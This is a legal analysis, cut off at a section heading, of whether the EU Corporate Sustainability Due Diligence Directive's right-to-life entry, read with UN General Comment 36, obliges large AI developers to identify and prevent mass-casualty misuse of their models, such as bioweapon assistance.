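# The right to life and mass-casualty AI misuse in EU corporate due diligence law

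## The directive, the Covenant and the argument that joins them

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2024), known as the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, obliges very large companies to look for harm that their business may do to people and the environment, and to act on what they find. An annex lists the human rights that the directive covers. Most entries concern workers, children, land and pollution, but the first is the right to life, which the annex ties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty of 1966. It is an open question whether that entry obliges an AI developer to look for, and try to prevent, a stranger's use of its model to kill a great many people. The national rules that carry out the directive apply only from 26 July 2029, so no court or supervisory authority has had occasion to decide the question, and any answer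 before then is interpretation.

An EU directive binds member states, and binds companies only through them. Each state must write rules to the same effect into its own law, which is called transposition, and companies must then follow those national rules. Most obligations in the directive therefore begin with "member states shall ensure that companies". "The directive requires companies to" is shorthand for "the directive requires member states to make companies".

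### Human rights due diligence

In human rights due diligence, a company looks for the risks that its business poses to other people, whereas in commercial due diligence a buyer looks for risks to itself before buying a company. The idea took its present form in the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the political scientist John Ruggie drafted and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Guiding Principles, states have a duty to protect people against abuse by others, including companies, while companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means they should avoid infringing them and deal with harm in which they are involved. A company uses due diligence to find out whether it is meeting that responsibility and to show others that it is. The Guiding Principles are not legally binding, but the directive turns a good part of them into law.

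Article 5 of the directive sets out the cycle.

- The company builds due diligence into its policies and its risk management, with a written policy and a code of conduct.
- It identifies and assesses actual and potential adverse impacts, with a broad scoping exercise first and a closer look where harm seems most likely and most severe; if it cannot deal with everything at once, it ranks the impacts by severity and likelihood.
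- It prevents or mitigates the potential impacts, and ends or minimises the actual ones.
- Where it has caused harm, alone or jointly, it provides remediation, which means putting the victims as nearly as possible where they would have been.
- It consults stakeholders, a group that includes people whose rights its products could directly affect.
- It runs a complaints procedure and a channel through which people can report concerns anonymously or in confidence.
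- At least every five years, and sooner if new risks appear, it checks whether its measures work.
- It reports publicly on all this, as a rule in an annual statement.

The argument depends on the term "adverse human rights impact", which Article 3(1)(c) defines as an impact on persons that results from an abuse of a protected human right. A right named in the annex (a "listed right") qualifies without further conditions. A right that appears only in one of the underlying treaties qualifies if further conditions are met, including that the company could reasonably have foreseen the risk. An impact is potential if it has not happened but could. Article 10, on prevention, covers potential impacts that a company has identified or should have identified, so a company cannot avoid the duty by not looking for them.

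The duty covers the company's own operations, those of its subsidiaries, and its "chain of activities". The chain includes upstream business partners, such as suppliers and firms that help to develop a product or service. It includes downstream partners only if they distribute, transport or store a product for the company.

### Adopted, postponed, cut back

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the directive on 13 June 2024. According to the European Commission, it entered into force on 25 July 2024. As adopted, it would have started applying to the first companies in July 2027. An amending directive of April 2025 postponed the dates without changing the obligations.

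*Directive (EU) 2026/470* of 24 February 2026 reduced companies' due diligence obligations as part of a wider European Union programme to cut reporting burdens and make European business more competitive. It confined the duty to the largest companies, lengthened the interval between routine checks to five years and capped fines at 3% of a company's net worldwide turnover. It removed the obligation to adopt a climate transition plan. It also deleted Article 29(1), which would have required every member state to make companies liable in damages for breaches of their due diligence obligations. Victims still have a right to full compensation if national law holds a company liable for such a breach. The legal scholar Giesela Rühl (2026), in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, urges member states to provide for civil liability even though the directive no longer requires it.

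The cuts changed less for the right to life than this list may suggest. In the European Union's consolidated text of 18 March 2026, which distinguishes the 2024 passages from the amendments, the definition of an adverse human rights impact and the annex entry on the right to life both keep their 2024 wording. The law firm Loyens & Loeff's *ACM Gives The Green Light To The Dutch CSDDD Implementation* (2026) reports a similar view of the directive as a whole from the Dutch competition authority, which is to supervise companies under the Dutch draft law. The authority considers that the amendments narrowed the directive's scope but left its substance. This is an early indication from only one regulator, and it concerns the general framework rather than the right to life.

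Member states must adopt their national laws by 26 July 2028 and apply them from 26 July 2029. The reporting rules apply to financial years that start on or after 1 January 2030. The Commission must issue its main guidelines for companies, on how to identify, rank and address impacts, by 26 July 2027, and further guidelines by 26 July 2028. By 26 July 2031 it must also review the directive and consider whether the annex needs changing and whether high-risk sectors need their own approach.

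The directive appears not to have been amended again as of mid-November 2026, but the pressure to amend it continues. In August the US ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, called on the EU to honour its promise in the 2025 trade agreement that the directive would not unduly restrict transatlantic trade. American companies had wanted more than the February cuts gave them. Some, including ExxonMobil, sought changes as broad as a complete exemption for foreign firms, according to the Reuters dispatch in Gulf Times' *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments* (2026). In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Joint Trade Association Letter to Senate Leadership re EU CSDDD* (2026), published on 13 November, business groups called the directive a threat to the American economy and sovereignty.

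One US demand is that due diligence by US businesses cover only their EU subsidiaries and goods produced in the EU, according to the National Law Review's *EU CS3D and CSRD*. A model that an American parent company trains, tests and releases from California would then probably escape the duty, regardless of how the right to life is interpreted. This is still only a demand. The Commission is now preparing its guidelines, which the National Law Review notes cannot change the substance of the directive but will influence how authorities enforce it.

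### The Covenant and its Committee

The UN General Assembly adopted the Covenant in 1966, and it has been in force since 1976. More than 170 states have joined, including every EU member state. It protects civil liberties such as freedom of expression, the right to a fair trial and freedom from torture. Its obligations fall on the states that are party to it, which undertake to respect these rights and ensure them to people within their jurisdiction. Under Article 6(1), every human being has an inherent right to life, the law must protect that right, and nobody may be arbitrarily deprived of life.

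The Human Rights Committee, a body of eighteen independent experts elected by the states parties, monitors how states implement the Covenant. (The Human Rights Council, which endorsed the Guiding Principles, is a separate body made up of governments.) The Committee examines the reports that states must submit on their own conduct, and it hears complaints from individuals against states that have accepted its complaints procedure. It cannot hear complaints against companies.

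The Committee publishes general comments, in which it explains how it interprets particular articles of the Covenant. General Comment 36 (2018) covers Article 6. General comments are not part of the treaty and do not bind the states that signed it, but the International Court of Justice said in its 2010 *Diallo* judgment that it should give great weight to the Committee's interpretation. It is less clear how much weight a court should give that interpretation when applying an EU directive. The annex entry on the right to life refers to Article 6(1) but not to the Committee or its comments.

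### The argument in five steps

The argument concerns mass-casualty misuse, in which someone outside the developer uses an AI system to help kill, or try to kill, many people, for example with a biological or chemical weapon or through a cyberattack on essential services.

1. The right to life is a listed right, so an impact on people that results from an abuse of it is an adverse human rights impact.
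2. The annex requires a reading of that right in line with Article 6(1) of the Covenant.
3. In General Comment 36 the Human Rights Committee reads Article 6 as covering reasonably foreseeable threats to life that come from private persons.
4. Mass-casualty misuse of an AI system is such a threat.
5. A developer within the scope of the directive must therefore identify that misuse as a potential adverse impact and take appropriate measures to prevent it.

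Steps 1 and 2 mostly restate the annex and leave little to dispute, except how far the annex's one example of an abuse, which involves security guards, affects how the whole entry should be read.

Step 3 accurately reports the Committee's view. But the Committee was describing what states must guard against, while the directive's test is whether an impact results from an abuse of the right, and the duties in question are those of companies. The argument therefore has to assume that a company can abuse people's right to life by contributing to a private threat from which a state would have to protect them. The five steps leave this premise out. The Guiding Principles give some reason to doubt it, since they reserve the duty to protect for states. But all the human rights treaties that the annex cites address states, so the drafters must have expected some translation from state duties to company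 conduct. Otherwise the list would have no effect. The dispute is over how much of the state's duty carries over to companies.

Step 4 depends partly on evidence. Almost any powerful technology could foreseeably help somebody to kill, so the argument needs a threshold for when a threat becomes reasonably foreseeable. That threshold lies somewhere between a vague worry that a model might be dangerous and a test result showing that it is.

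The conclusion in step 5 also assumes that the developer is large enough for the directive to apply and that a killing by a stranger can count as an impact of the developer's business. The second assumption is harder to establish. Under Article 8, companies must look for impacts arising from their own operations, those of their subsidiaries and those of business partners in the chain of activities. A terrorist who subscribes to the model is not a subsidiary and does not distribute, transport or store anything for the company. The argument therefore works only if the design and release of the model count as the company's own operations and the deaths would arise from them.

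Even if the argument succeeds, the duty to "prevent" an impact only requires a company to take appropriate measures. These are measures that can address the impact effectively, are proportionate to its severity and likelihood, and are reasonably available to the company. A developer could take all of them and an attack could still happen.

### A test case

Suppose that in 2030 a developer that meets the directive's size thresholds has finished training a new model. Before release, its staff test whether the model could help people make a biological weapon. They find that a small group with some laboratory training would get materially further with the model's help than with textbooks and the internet. Safeguards reduce this help, but the tests do not show that they remove it.

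The company must now decide whether and how to release the model. It could withhold the model, offer it to a few customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, or offer it to the general public through its own servers, where it can filter requests and close accounts. It could also publish the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model. Anyone with suitable hardware could then run the model and remove its safeguards, and the company could not withdraw it.

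Nobody outside the company has used the model yet, and nobody has come to harm. The company knows of no group planning an attack, has no contract with one and does not want one as a customer. It does have a written report of its own test results.

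## How the annex lists the right to life

Part I, Section 1 of the annex lists rights and prohibitions one by one, starting with the right to life. Section 2 lists the treaties they are drawn from: the Covenant, its companion covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, the Convention on the Rights of the Child, and eight conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO). Article 3(1)(c) defines an adverse human rights impact in two parts, one covering the rights listed in Section 1 and the other covering rights that appear only in the treaties (unlisted rights).

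The limb for unlisted rights adds three conditions.

- A company or other legal entity must be capable of abusing the right.
- The abuse must directly impair a legal interest that the treaties protect.
- The company could reasonably have foreseen the risk to the right, given its operations and chain of activities, its sector, and where and how it works.

The Covenant protects freedom of expression, but Section 1 does not list it. If a social network deleted journalists' posts at a government's request, a supervisory authority would therefore have to establish that companies can abuse this right and that this company could have foreseen the risk. The authority would not have to establish either point if a mining company's guards shot a demonstrator, because Section 1 lists the right to life.

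The legislature has therefore settled that a company can abuse the right to life. An AI developer could not defend itself by arguing that only states can do so, but it could still argue that its own conduct was not an abuse.

The definition also does not require foreseeability for a listed right. Recital 32 confirms this by applying the foreseeability condition only to unlisted rights in the adopted text (Council of the European Union, 2024). (Recitals are the numbered explanations before the articles of an EU law. They are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles.) Foreseeability still matters at the next stage, under Article 10, because a company is hardly at fault for failing to identify a danger that nobody could have foreseen. The developer can therefore still argue that it had no duty to find the danger in advance, though not that an unforeseeable killing was no adverse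 impact.

FIDH's *Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2024), a guide from a coalition of civil society organisations, urged member states to drop the conditions for unlisted rights from the definition of human rights impacts when they wrote their national laws. Recital 31 left states free to adopt stricter definitions. But the 2026 amendments replaced Article 4, which governs how far national law may diverge from the directive, so states may now have less freedom to do this. For the right to life, the conditions matter only if a court reads the annex entry narrowly.

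### The wording of point 1

Point 1 requires the right to life to be "interpreted in line with Article 6(1)" of the Covenant. The drafters lost little by leaving out the rest of Article 6, which mostly concerns the death penalty. Only a state can comply with Article 6(1)'s requirement that the law protect the right to life, but its ban on arbitrary deprivation of life does not specify a perpetrator, so it is easy to apply to a company whose staff kill someone. Applying the ban to a company that merely failed to guard against a danger is harder and depends on the Human Rights Committee's interpretation. How much weight that interpretation has for companies is a separate problem.

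The reference to the Covenant does not limit the duty to countries that have joined it. The European Commission's *Legal analysis of the current draft LBI* (2024) compares the directive with a draft UN treaty on business and human rights (the "legally binding instrument" of the title). It states that a company's duties do not depend on where an impact might arise, or on whether that country has ratified the relevant treaty. The paper is not an official EU position, but the directive's text contains no such condition either. An attack in a country that has not joined the Covenant would therefore count the same as one in Belgium.

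The entry gives one example of an abuse, in which security guards protecting a company's "resources, facilities or personnel" cause a death because the company did not properly instruct or control them. The company contributes to the death only through this omission. It need not employ the guards, because the example covers public guards, who may be police officers or soldiers and answer to the state. Still, the guards work for the company's benefit, and it was in a position to tell them how to behave.

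Recital 32 gives no reason for choosing guards as the example, but the likely background is killings at mining and oil sites, where companies often rely on armed contractors or local police. By 2000 these killings had caused so much controversy that the American and British governments, several companies and human rights groups drew up voluntary principles on security. The example itself probably comes from Germany's supply chain act of 2021, whose prohibition on the use of security forces has much the same words about a lack of instruction or control. The German act uses those words to define what that prohibition covers, while the directive uses them to illustrate a wider right.

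Point 2 of the annex, on torture and cruel treatment, repeats the guards example. No other entry has it.

### Does the example limit the entry?

On the broad reading, other ways of causing death can be abuses of the right to life besides the annex's example of guards causing a death, because abuse of the right "includes, but is not restricted to" that example. This reading fits recital 32, which describes the directive as an attempt to cover human rights comprehensively.

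The narrow reading relies on a common rule of interpretation that general words take their meaning from the specific words beside them. The specific words here concern people who act for the company and whom it could have supervised. On this reading, the entry might also cover a driver the company hired to move explosives, but not a customer who turned its product into a weapon. The directive's purpose gives this reading some support. The main examples of human rights problems in the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive on Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence* (2022) were forced labour, child labour, unsafe workplaces and the exploitation of workers. These all arise in a business or its supply chain, and none involves the misuse of a product.

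But the narrow reading gives the words "not restricted to" very little effect, and it does not fit how the drafters limited rights elsewhere in the annex. When they wanted to confine a right to people in a company's care, they put the limit into the right itself. Point 1 contains no such limit, whereas point 7 protects workers' access to housing only if the company provides the accommodation, and their access to food and water only in the workplace.

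The narrow reading also gives odd results in cases unrelated to AI. In the same memorandum, the Commission cited the 2019 collapse of a mining-waste dam at Brumadinho in Brazil, which killed about 270 people, as an example of what happens when companies neglect due diligence. No guard or other agent of the company attacked anyone, so if point 1 covered only killings by people acting for the company, those deaths would not involve the right to life. Lawyers would have to deal with them under the entries on working conditions and pollution. The drafters are unlikely to have intended this.

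The drafters seem to have included the example about guards to bring in a doubtful case. A company clearly abuses the right to life if its managers order a killing, but when a guard kills someone, the company could reply that he was a policeman and not its responsibility. An example added to bring one case in is a poor reason to read the annex as keeping others out. An AI developer could argue in response that if a policeman guarding a mine was doubtful enough to need a mention, a stranger who had never met anyone from the company needed one even more, and the annex does not mention him.

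### Point 15 and threats to life without a killer

Point 15 prohibits measurable environmental degradation, such as water or air pollution, that has any of several consequences, including denying a person access to safe drinking water or harming a person's health or safety. The annex links this prohibition too to Article 6(1) of the Covenant, along with two articles of the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights.

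This is evidence for the broad reading. The drafters thought Article 6(1) relevant to a factory that poisons a river, even though no guards are involved and the factory may never learn who drinks the water. They evidently did not limit the right to life to shootings by company guards. Nor did they require a death, since harm to health or safety is enough under point 15. Recital 35 goes further and mentions epidemics among the health effects that companies should avoid through their environmental due diligence, so the legislature was familiar with the idea that a business might help cause mass illness.

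The developer's lawyers would answer that point 15 supports the opposite reading, because the drafters would not have needed a separate entry for pollution if point 1 already covered every way a company can endanger life. They would argue that when the drafters wanted to go beyond direct killing, they did so expressly and with detailed conditions, and that they wrote no such entry for dangerous products. Point 15 also prohibits "causing" environmental degradation, and recital 35 concerns epidemics that result from such degradation, so neither addresses a stranger who releases a pathogen.

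The argument that point 15 would be superfluous is the weaker part of this answer. Point 15 also covers damage to food production, sanitation and ecosystems, and Article 3(1)(b) uses it to define adverse environmental impacts. Overlap is also common in the annex. A child in forced labour falls under point 10 on the worst forms of child labour and point 11 on forced labour, and perhaps also under point 12 on slavery, but this overlap is no reason to read point 11 as excluding children. The remark about causation is stronger. Point 15 shows that Article 6(1) can extend to indirect and diffuse harm, but the harm it describes comes from what the company or its business partners do, not from a murder committed by someone else.

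The broad reading is better. It answers the objection that point 1 concerns only guards and people like them. But anything outside the example must still be an "abuse", and most of the remaining difficulty is in interpreting that word.

If a court adopted the narrow reading, a claimant might try the limb for unlisted rights instead. This would be awkward, because the right to life is listed. The claimant might get around this by relying on Article 6 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which protects children's right to life and which Section 1 does not cite. The claimant would then have to meet all three conditions, including foreseeability, and could rely only on the danger to children.

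### From "violation" to "abuse"

The 2022 annex listed the violation of a "right to life and security" and tied it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a 1948 UN resolution that states never ratified. The final text drops "and security", ties the right to a treaty that binds every member state, adds a reference to guards and replaces "violation" with "abuse".

Little in the record of the final negotiations explains why. Parliament and the governments held five rounds of talks between June and December 2023. In the Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024), dated 2 February, officials told member states that the logic of the annex was unchanged. The additions they mentioned included vulnerable groups and labour conventions, but not the right to life or guards. The ambassadors of the member states endorsed a compromise on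 15 March, according to the Council of the European Union's *Letter to the Chair of the JURI Committee of the European Parliament* (2024). The governments' disagreement at this stage was about which companies the directive should cover. Between the February text and the adopted one, the negotiators raised the employee threshold for EU companies from 500 to 1,000 and the turnover threshold from €150 million to €450 million. They hardly changed the recital on abuses of human rights.

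The February summary still used the phrase "abuse or violation" in a sentence covering both human rights and environmental rules, so the two words may only reflect the two subjects. The adopted articles more consistently use "abuse" for human rights and "breach" for environmental prohibitions. International human rights lawyers usually speak of violations by states and abuses by private parties, so the change to "abuse" makes the definition fit companies better. Nothing indicates that the drafters meant it to narrow the duty.

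The word "abuse" may still have narrowed the duty. Under the UN Guiding Principles, due diligence is about adverse impacts, and a company does not have to ask first whether anyone has committed an abuse. Some specialists in business and human rights have objected that "abuse" sounds like a breach of a state's legal duty, and that authorities may therefore set too high a threshold. A developer could argue that selling a general-purpose model with reasonable safeguards is lawful and useful, and that nobody would ordinarily call it an abuse of the right to life, even if a customer later used the model to cause great harm.

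The directive does not define "abuse". Recital 32 calls for interpretation in line with international human rights law, which includes the Covenant, and how the Covenant applies to companies is disputed. Recital 37 refers companies to two guides to the Guiding Principles for examples of how their activities may affect human rights. This suggests the drafters expected "abuse" and "impact" to have much the same meaning.

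The European Commission's comparison of the directive with the draft UN treaty also supports the broad reading. The draft treaty defines an abuse as an act or omission, in connection with business activities, that reduces or removes a person's ability to enjoy a human right. Any business conduct that leads to such harm is therefore an abuse, whereas under the directive harm qualifies only if it results from an abuse. Commission officials nevertheless described the two approaches as similar, and noted that the directive's duties to prevent and end impacts extend to those a company causes by omission. However, the comparison comes from a staff paper written to prepare for treaty negotiations, and nobody was considering AI models at the time.

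Article 3(1)(c) also does not specify who must commit the abuse. It could be the company, by releasing a dangerous model without adequate precautions. Or it could be the attacker, since murder is an obvious abuse of the right to life, and later articles would then deal with the company's connection to it. The text gives some support to each reading. A business partner's abuse can count, so the abuser need not be the company that owes the duty. But the part on unlisted rights covers rights that "a company or legal entity" can abuse, and a terrorist is usually neither. In the guards example, too, the failure is the company's own.

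If the abuse must be the company's, an authority would have to prove that the release fell short of what human rights law expects of a business. If the attacker's abuse is enough, that part of the definition is easy to satisfy, and the dispute would be over whether his crime is an impact of the developer's operations. The guards example fits the first reading better, because the guards' killing counts as an abuse only where the company failed to instruct or control them. On that reading, a careful developer would have a defence within the definition itself, before the question of appropriate measures arose.

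Under Article 3(2), the Commission may amend the annex without new legislation, unless Parliament or the Council objects. It may add provisions from treaties that all member states have ratified, if they fall within a right already on the list, or update the treaty references as international law develops. It could not use this power to create a separate entry for dangerous technology, or to add General Comment 36 to point 1, because states do not ratify general comments.

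### Exposure to danger as an impact

Suppose the developer in the test case releases its model to the public, and a small group can now make a weapon it could not make before. The group has not yet decided to do anything. It is debatable whether the people the group might kill have already suffered an "impact on persons".

People who are put in greater danger without their agreement have arguably been harmed. Point 15 lists harm to a person's safety separately from harm to health, which suggests that a loss of safety can itself be a harm. The draft UN treaty's definition supports a similar conclusion if a greater risk of death reduces a person's ability to enjoy the right to life.

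The directive is better read as treating exposure to a risk of death as a potential impact. The guards example involves an actual death. The directive also distinguishes throughout between actual and potential impacts, and few impacts would be merely potential if every serious risk counted as an actual one. Remediation would also make little sense, since it is hard to see what a developer could restore to several million people who had unknowingly been at slightly greater risk.

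A company must look for both potential and actual adverse impacts and take appropriate measures against either. What is appropriate depends partly on severity, which includes the number of people an impact "may" affect and whether it is reversible. Article 3(1)(l) gives harm to human life as an example of what makes an impact severe by its nature. If the deaths feared in the test case would be an adverse impact at all, the developer has to act on its test results before release, whether the impact is classed as potential or actual.

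Whether the risk counts as an actual impact matters mainly after release. If it did, the company would have to try to end it and might owe remediation even though no attack had taken place. A company that had published the weights could no longer end the risk, so its compliance would depend almost entirely on what it did before publishing them.

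## What General Comment 36 says about private threats and weapons

About ten of the seventy paragraphs in the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* bear on mass-casualty misuse, and nearly all of those are addressed to states. In some the Committee writes that states "must" act and in others that they "should", and the effort it expects ranges from reasonable measures to all necessary ones. Any developer's duty derived from the comment therefore depends on which paragraph it is based on.

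### Foreseeable harm and near misses

In paragraph 6, the Committee defines a deprivation of life as life-ending harm that is caused by an act or omission and that someone either intended or could have foreseen and prevented. The definition does not specify who must cause the harm, so it is easier to apply to a company than most of what follows it. For an AI developer, publishing a dangerous model would be an act, and ignoring its own test results would be an omission. But the Committee does not explain whether the developer's conduct still counts as a cause of death when an attacker decides to kill.

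Article 6(1) prohibits only arbitrary deprivations of life. Under paragraph 12, a killing can be arbitrary even if national law allows it, because the term also covers conduct that is unjust, unreasonable or disproportionate. A developer could not defend itself merely by showing that no law prohibited the release. The Committee applies this test to private people who kill in self-defence as well as to the police, so it accepts that private people can also act arbitrarily. However, the Committee gives no example involving a dangerous product, and its more detailed requirements, such as using no more force than is needed to meet the threat, do not fit such a case.

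Paragraph 6 leaves out injuries and threats of injury. The Committee covers those under the right to security of person, which has its own entry in the directive's annex. Under paragraph 7, however, a state may breach Article 6 even if nobody dies. States must refrain from arbitrary killing and exercise due diligence to protect people from killings by others, and both duties extend to reasonably foreseeable threats that could cause death.

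Paragraph 7 is weak support for treating people's exposure to danger as already an abuse of their right to life, and so an actual impact, because the authority behind it is narrower than its wording. In *Chongwe v. Zambia*, the first case the Committee cites, police had shot and wounded an opposition politician, who survived. Paragraph 27 refers back to the same point and requires an investigation when someone has used potentially lethal force, even if the victim lived. Both involve an attack that had already happened, whereas the people whom the model in the test case might endanger are several steps further from harm. Paragraph 7 better supports a duty to act before anyone dies, which the directive already contains.

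### Threats from private persons

Step 3 of the argument rests mainly on paragraph 18, where the Committee concludes that states must adopt any appropriate laws or other measures to protect life from "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including threats from private persons and entities. This duty applies even if the attacker and victims cannot yet be identified and the attack is not imminent. It clearly covers the threat of a terrorist with a biological weapon, provided that the threat is reasonably foreseeable.

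The duty to protect life from private threats is hard to apply to companies because the Committee derives it from the requirement of protection by law, which only a state can meet, and not from the ban on arbitrary deprivation of life. Paragraph 21 adds a second source, the general duty in Article 2(1) of the Covenant to ensure the rights it protects. The annex entry on the right to life does not mention Article 2(1).

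Paragraph 21 also limits the duty. States must take reasonable measures against foreseeable private threats, but not measures that would burden them disproportionately. A state does not breach Article 6 merely because a murder occurs. The Committee calls this a due diligence obligation, meaning a standard of effort, while the directive uses the term for a procedure that companies follow. In practice the two are similar, since a company's "appropriate measures" must also be proportionate and available to it.

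More specifically, the Committee says that States must take adequate preventive measures against "reasonably foreseen" threats of murder by criminals, organised crime and militias, including terrorist groups. If it deliberately chose "foreseen" rather than "foreseeable", this part of the duty would cover only dangers that the authorities had recognised. That narrower reading is doubtful, because the sentence begins with "hence" and so illustrates the wider duty before it. In any case, the difference would matter little once a government had read the developer's test report.

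States should also reduce the spread of potentially lethal weapons to unauthorised people. The Committee was probably thinking of guns here, because it cites its earlier remarks on Angola and the United States, and paragraph 26 cites the same remarks on the United States on gun violence. A pathogen prepared for an attack would also be a potentially lethal weapon. Although a model that produced instructions for preparing it would not be a weapon in the ordinary sense, a government might reasonably restrict the model to keep unauthorised people from obtaining the pathogen.

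At the end of paragraph 21, the Committee says states must supervise private entities to prevent them from arbitrarily depriving people of life, and gives transport companies, hospitals and security firms as examples. This assumes, as the annex does, that a company can arbitrarily deprive someone of life. But the examples are all firms that carry people, treat them or use force on them. None makes a product that a customer then uses to kill a third person, so the list has the same weakness as the annex's example of security guards.

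### Harm abroad, assistance and cyberattacks

Paragraph 22 comes closest to the directive's subject. States must ensure that activities within their territory or jurisdiction are consistent with Article 6 if those activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the right to life of people abroad. The Committee expressly includes the activities of companies based in the state. It asks states to take account of international standards of corporate responsibility, citing the UN Guiding Principles.

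The paragraph gives some support to the premise missing from the five steps, that a company can abuse the right to life by contributing to a private threat. If a state has to check whether a company's activities are consistent with Article 6, it must be possible for them to be inconsistent with it. A supervisory authority under the directive would have to make a similar judgment. But the state still owes the duty, and the Committee does not explain which activities would be inconsistent with Article 6.

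The word "direct" in paragraph 22 is a further obstacle, since paragraphs 18 and 21 do not contain it. If a factory's waste poisons a river that flows into a neighbouring country, the impact on the people downstream is direct. But someone who makes a weapon with a model's help still has to finish it and decide to use it, so a court could easily call the developer's impact indirect. A claimant might answer that the Committee only wanted to exclude remote effects, such as deaths from a fall in trade, and that paragraph 22 applies only to harm abroad. On that view, a European government would have to protect its own residents against a wider range of private threats than it would people in Kenya. This is an odd result for the directive, which does not distinguish between victims by country.

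In paragraph 63, the Committee briefly recalls that states must not aid or assist non-state actors in activities that violate the right to life. The help a model might give a terrorist can fairly be called assistance. But the Committee takes the rule from the general law of state responsibility, under which a state is responsible only if it knows the circumstances of the wrongful act it assists. A developer that knows only that some future customer might misuse its model does not meet that requirement.

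In paragraph 26, the Committee discusses general conditions in society that endanger life, including gun violence, industrial accidents, pollution and disease. It recommends that states prepare, where necessary, contingency and disaster plans for events such as earthquakes, radioactive accidents and "massive cyberattacks resulting in disruption of essential services".

This recommendation is the only place where the Committee mentions a digital attack that could kill many people, and it makes it hard to argue that such attacks fall entirely outside Article 6. But it concerns preparedness for an attack, which includes keeping hospitals open, finding clean water and restoring electricity. Those are jobs for governments and the affected utilities. The recommendation contains no guidance for developers on how far to go in stopping their models from helping attackers.

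### Autonomous weapons

The Committee discusses autonomous machines only in paragraph 65. Under that paragraph, states that develop, use, buy or sell weapons must always consider how the weapons affect the right to life. The Committee gives the example of autonomous weapon systems "lacking in human compassion and judgment", which it says raise difficult legal and ethical questions, including who would be legally responsible for their use. It concludes that such systems should not be developed and put into operation, in war or in peace, unless it is clear that their use conforms with Article 6 and other relevant international law.

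This conclusion reverses the usual burden. Under paragraph 21 a state has to act when a threat is foreseeable, whereas under paragraph 65 it should not go ahead with a weapon until it can show that the weapon is lawful. Paragraph 65 does not apply to the AI model in the test case. Someone worried about AI might still want to cite it, because a similar rule for AI models would keep that model off the market until the developer had shown that it was safe enough.

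Autonomous weapons are systems that, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Some of them use no AI. A chatbot that helps students with chemistry, and might also help a poisoner, does not select or attack targets. Its developer is not a state and does not deal in weapons. The paragraph would apply to the chatbot's model only if the model became part of a weapon, for instance if an army used it to choose targets for drones. Even then, the army's government would have the duty to assess the weapon.

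The drafting history fits this reading. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Continues to Discuss Draft General Comment* (2016) describes the draft paragraph as one on new weapons and new methods of warfare. In another account of the first reading, UN Geneva (2016) mentions lethal autonomous robotics "for use in military operations". The members disagreed about a sentence on new weaponry, so they put it in square brackets and left it for later, according to a summary record of the UN Human Rights Committee. At the second reading in April 2018, they adopted introductory paragraphs on new weapons and on weapons of mass destruction (UN Geneva, *Human Rights Committee Continues to Discuss Draft General Comment*, 2018). The Committee kept to weapons but widened the range of uses. The final text is not restricted to military operations and expressly covers peacetime, so it would apply to an armed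 police robot.

### The talks in Geneva

There is still little "other relevant international law" on autonomous weapons. The general law of armed conflict applies to them, but no treaty deals with them specifically. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a few opponents can hold up an agreement.

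The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Delegates had a report from government experts that set out elements for an instrument but did not settle whether it should be binding. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations urged states to spend a year negotiating a binding protocol. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that about a hundred countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. Some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

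The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee in October. According to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*, the conference's president, Julien Thöni, said the parties would decide at the end of the process whether the text would be binding, non-binding or a mixture.

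Even a binding treaty would probably not affect most mass-casualty misuse, because the negotiators are discussing systems that select and attack targets. The one overlap is the use of such systems by private groups. Before the conference, A News reports, the UN human rights office warned that autonomous weapons aimed at people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibited them. If such a group built a published model into home-made drones, the model would be part of a weapon. Paragraph 21, on murder by armed groups and the spread of lethal weapons, would still fit the case better than paragraph 65, because the group is not a state.

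### Weapons of mass destruction

In paragraph 66, the UN Human Rights Committee states that the threat or use of weapons of mass destruction is incompatible with respect for the right to life. States must take "all necessary measures" to stop the proliferation of these weapons, including measures to prevent non-state actors from acquiring them. They must also refrain from developing, producing, selling or using them, destroy their existing stocks and guard against accidental use.

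This fits mass-casualty misuse far better than paragraph 65 does, mainly because the AI system only has to help someone acquire a weapon, and need not be one itself. People who want a biological weapon may get help from a laboratory supplier, a corrupt scientist or a computer program, and a government that wants to stop them has to consider all of these. Many governments already restrict exports of fermenters for this reason, although they are ordinary equipment in vaccine factories.

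The duty also begins before there are signs of an attack, because states must prevent the acquisition of the weapon. The model in the test case would help a group at the acquisition stage. The standard is also more demanding, because the Committee asks for all necessary measures and does not repeat the proviso in paragraph 21 about disproportionate burdens.

But the paragraph does not cover every kind of mass-casualty misuse. Clark (2018), in *The Human Rights Committee, the Right to Life and Nuclear Weapons*, notes that "weapons of mass destruction" is not a legal term of art and traces it to descriptions of the bombing of Guernica in the Spanish Civil War. The UN General Assembly used similar words in its first resolution, in 1946, for atomic weapons and any others "adaptable to mass destruction". A lawyer could argue that such a loose term covers a devastating cyberattack. But the treaties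 the Committee cites concern nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it had already dealt with cyberattacks in paragraph 26. An attack on a power grid would therefore come under the weaker general duties in paragraphs 18, 21 and 26.

### "In accordance with their international obligations"

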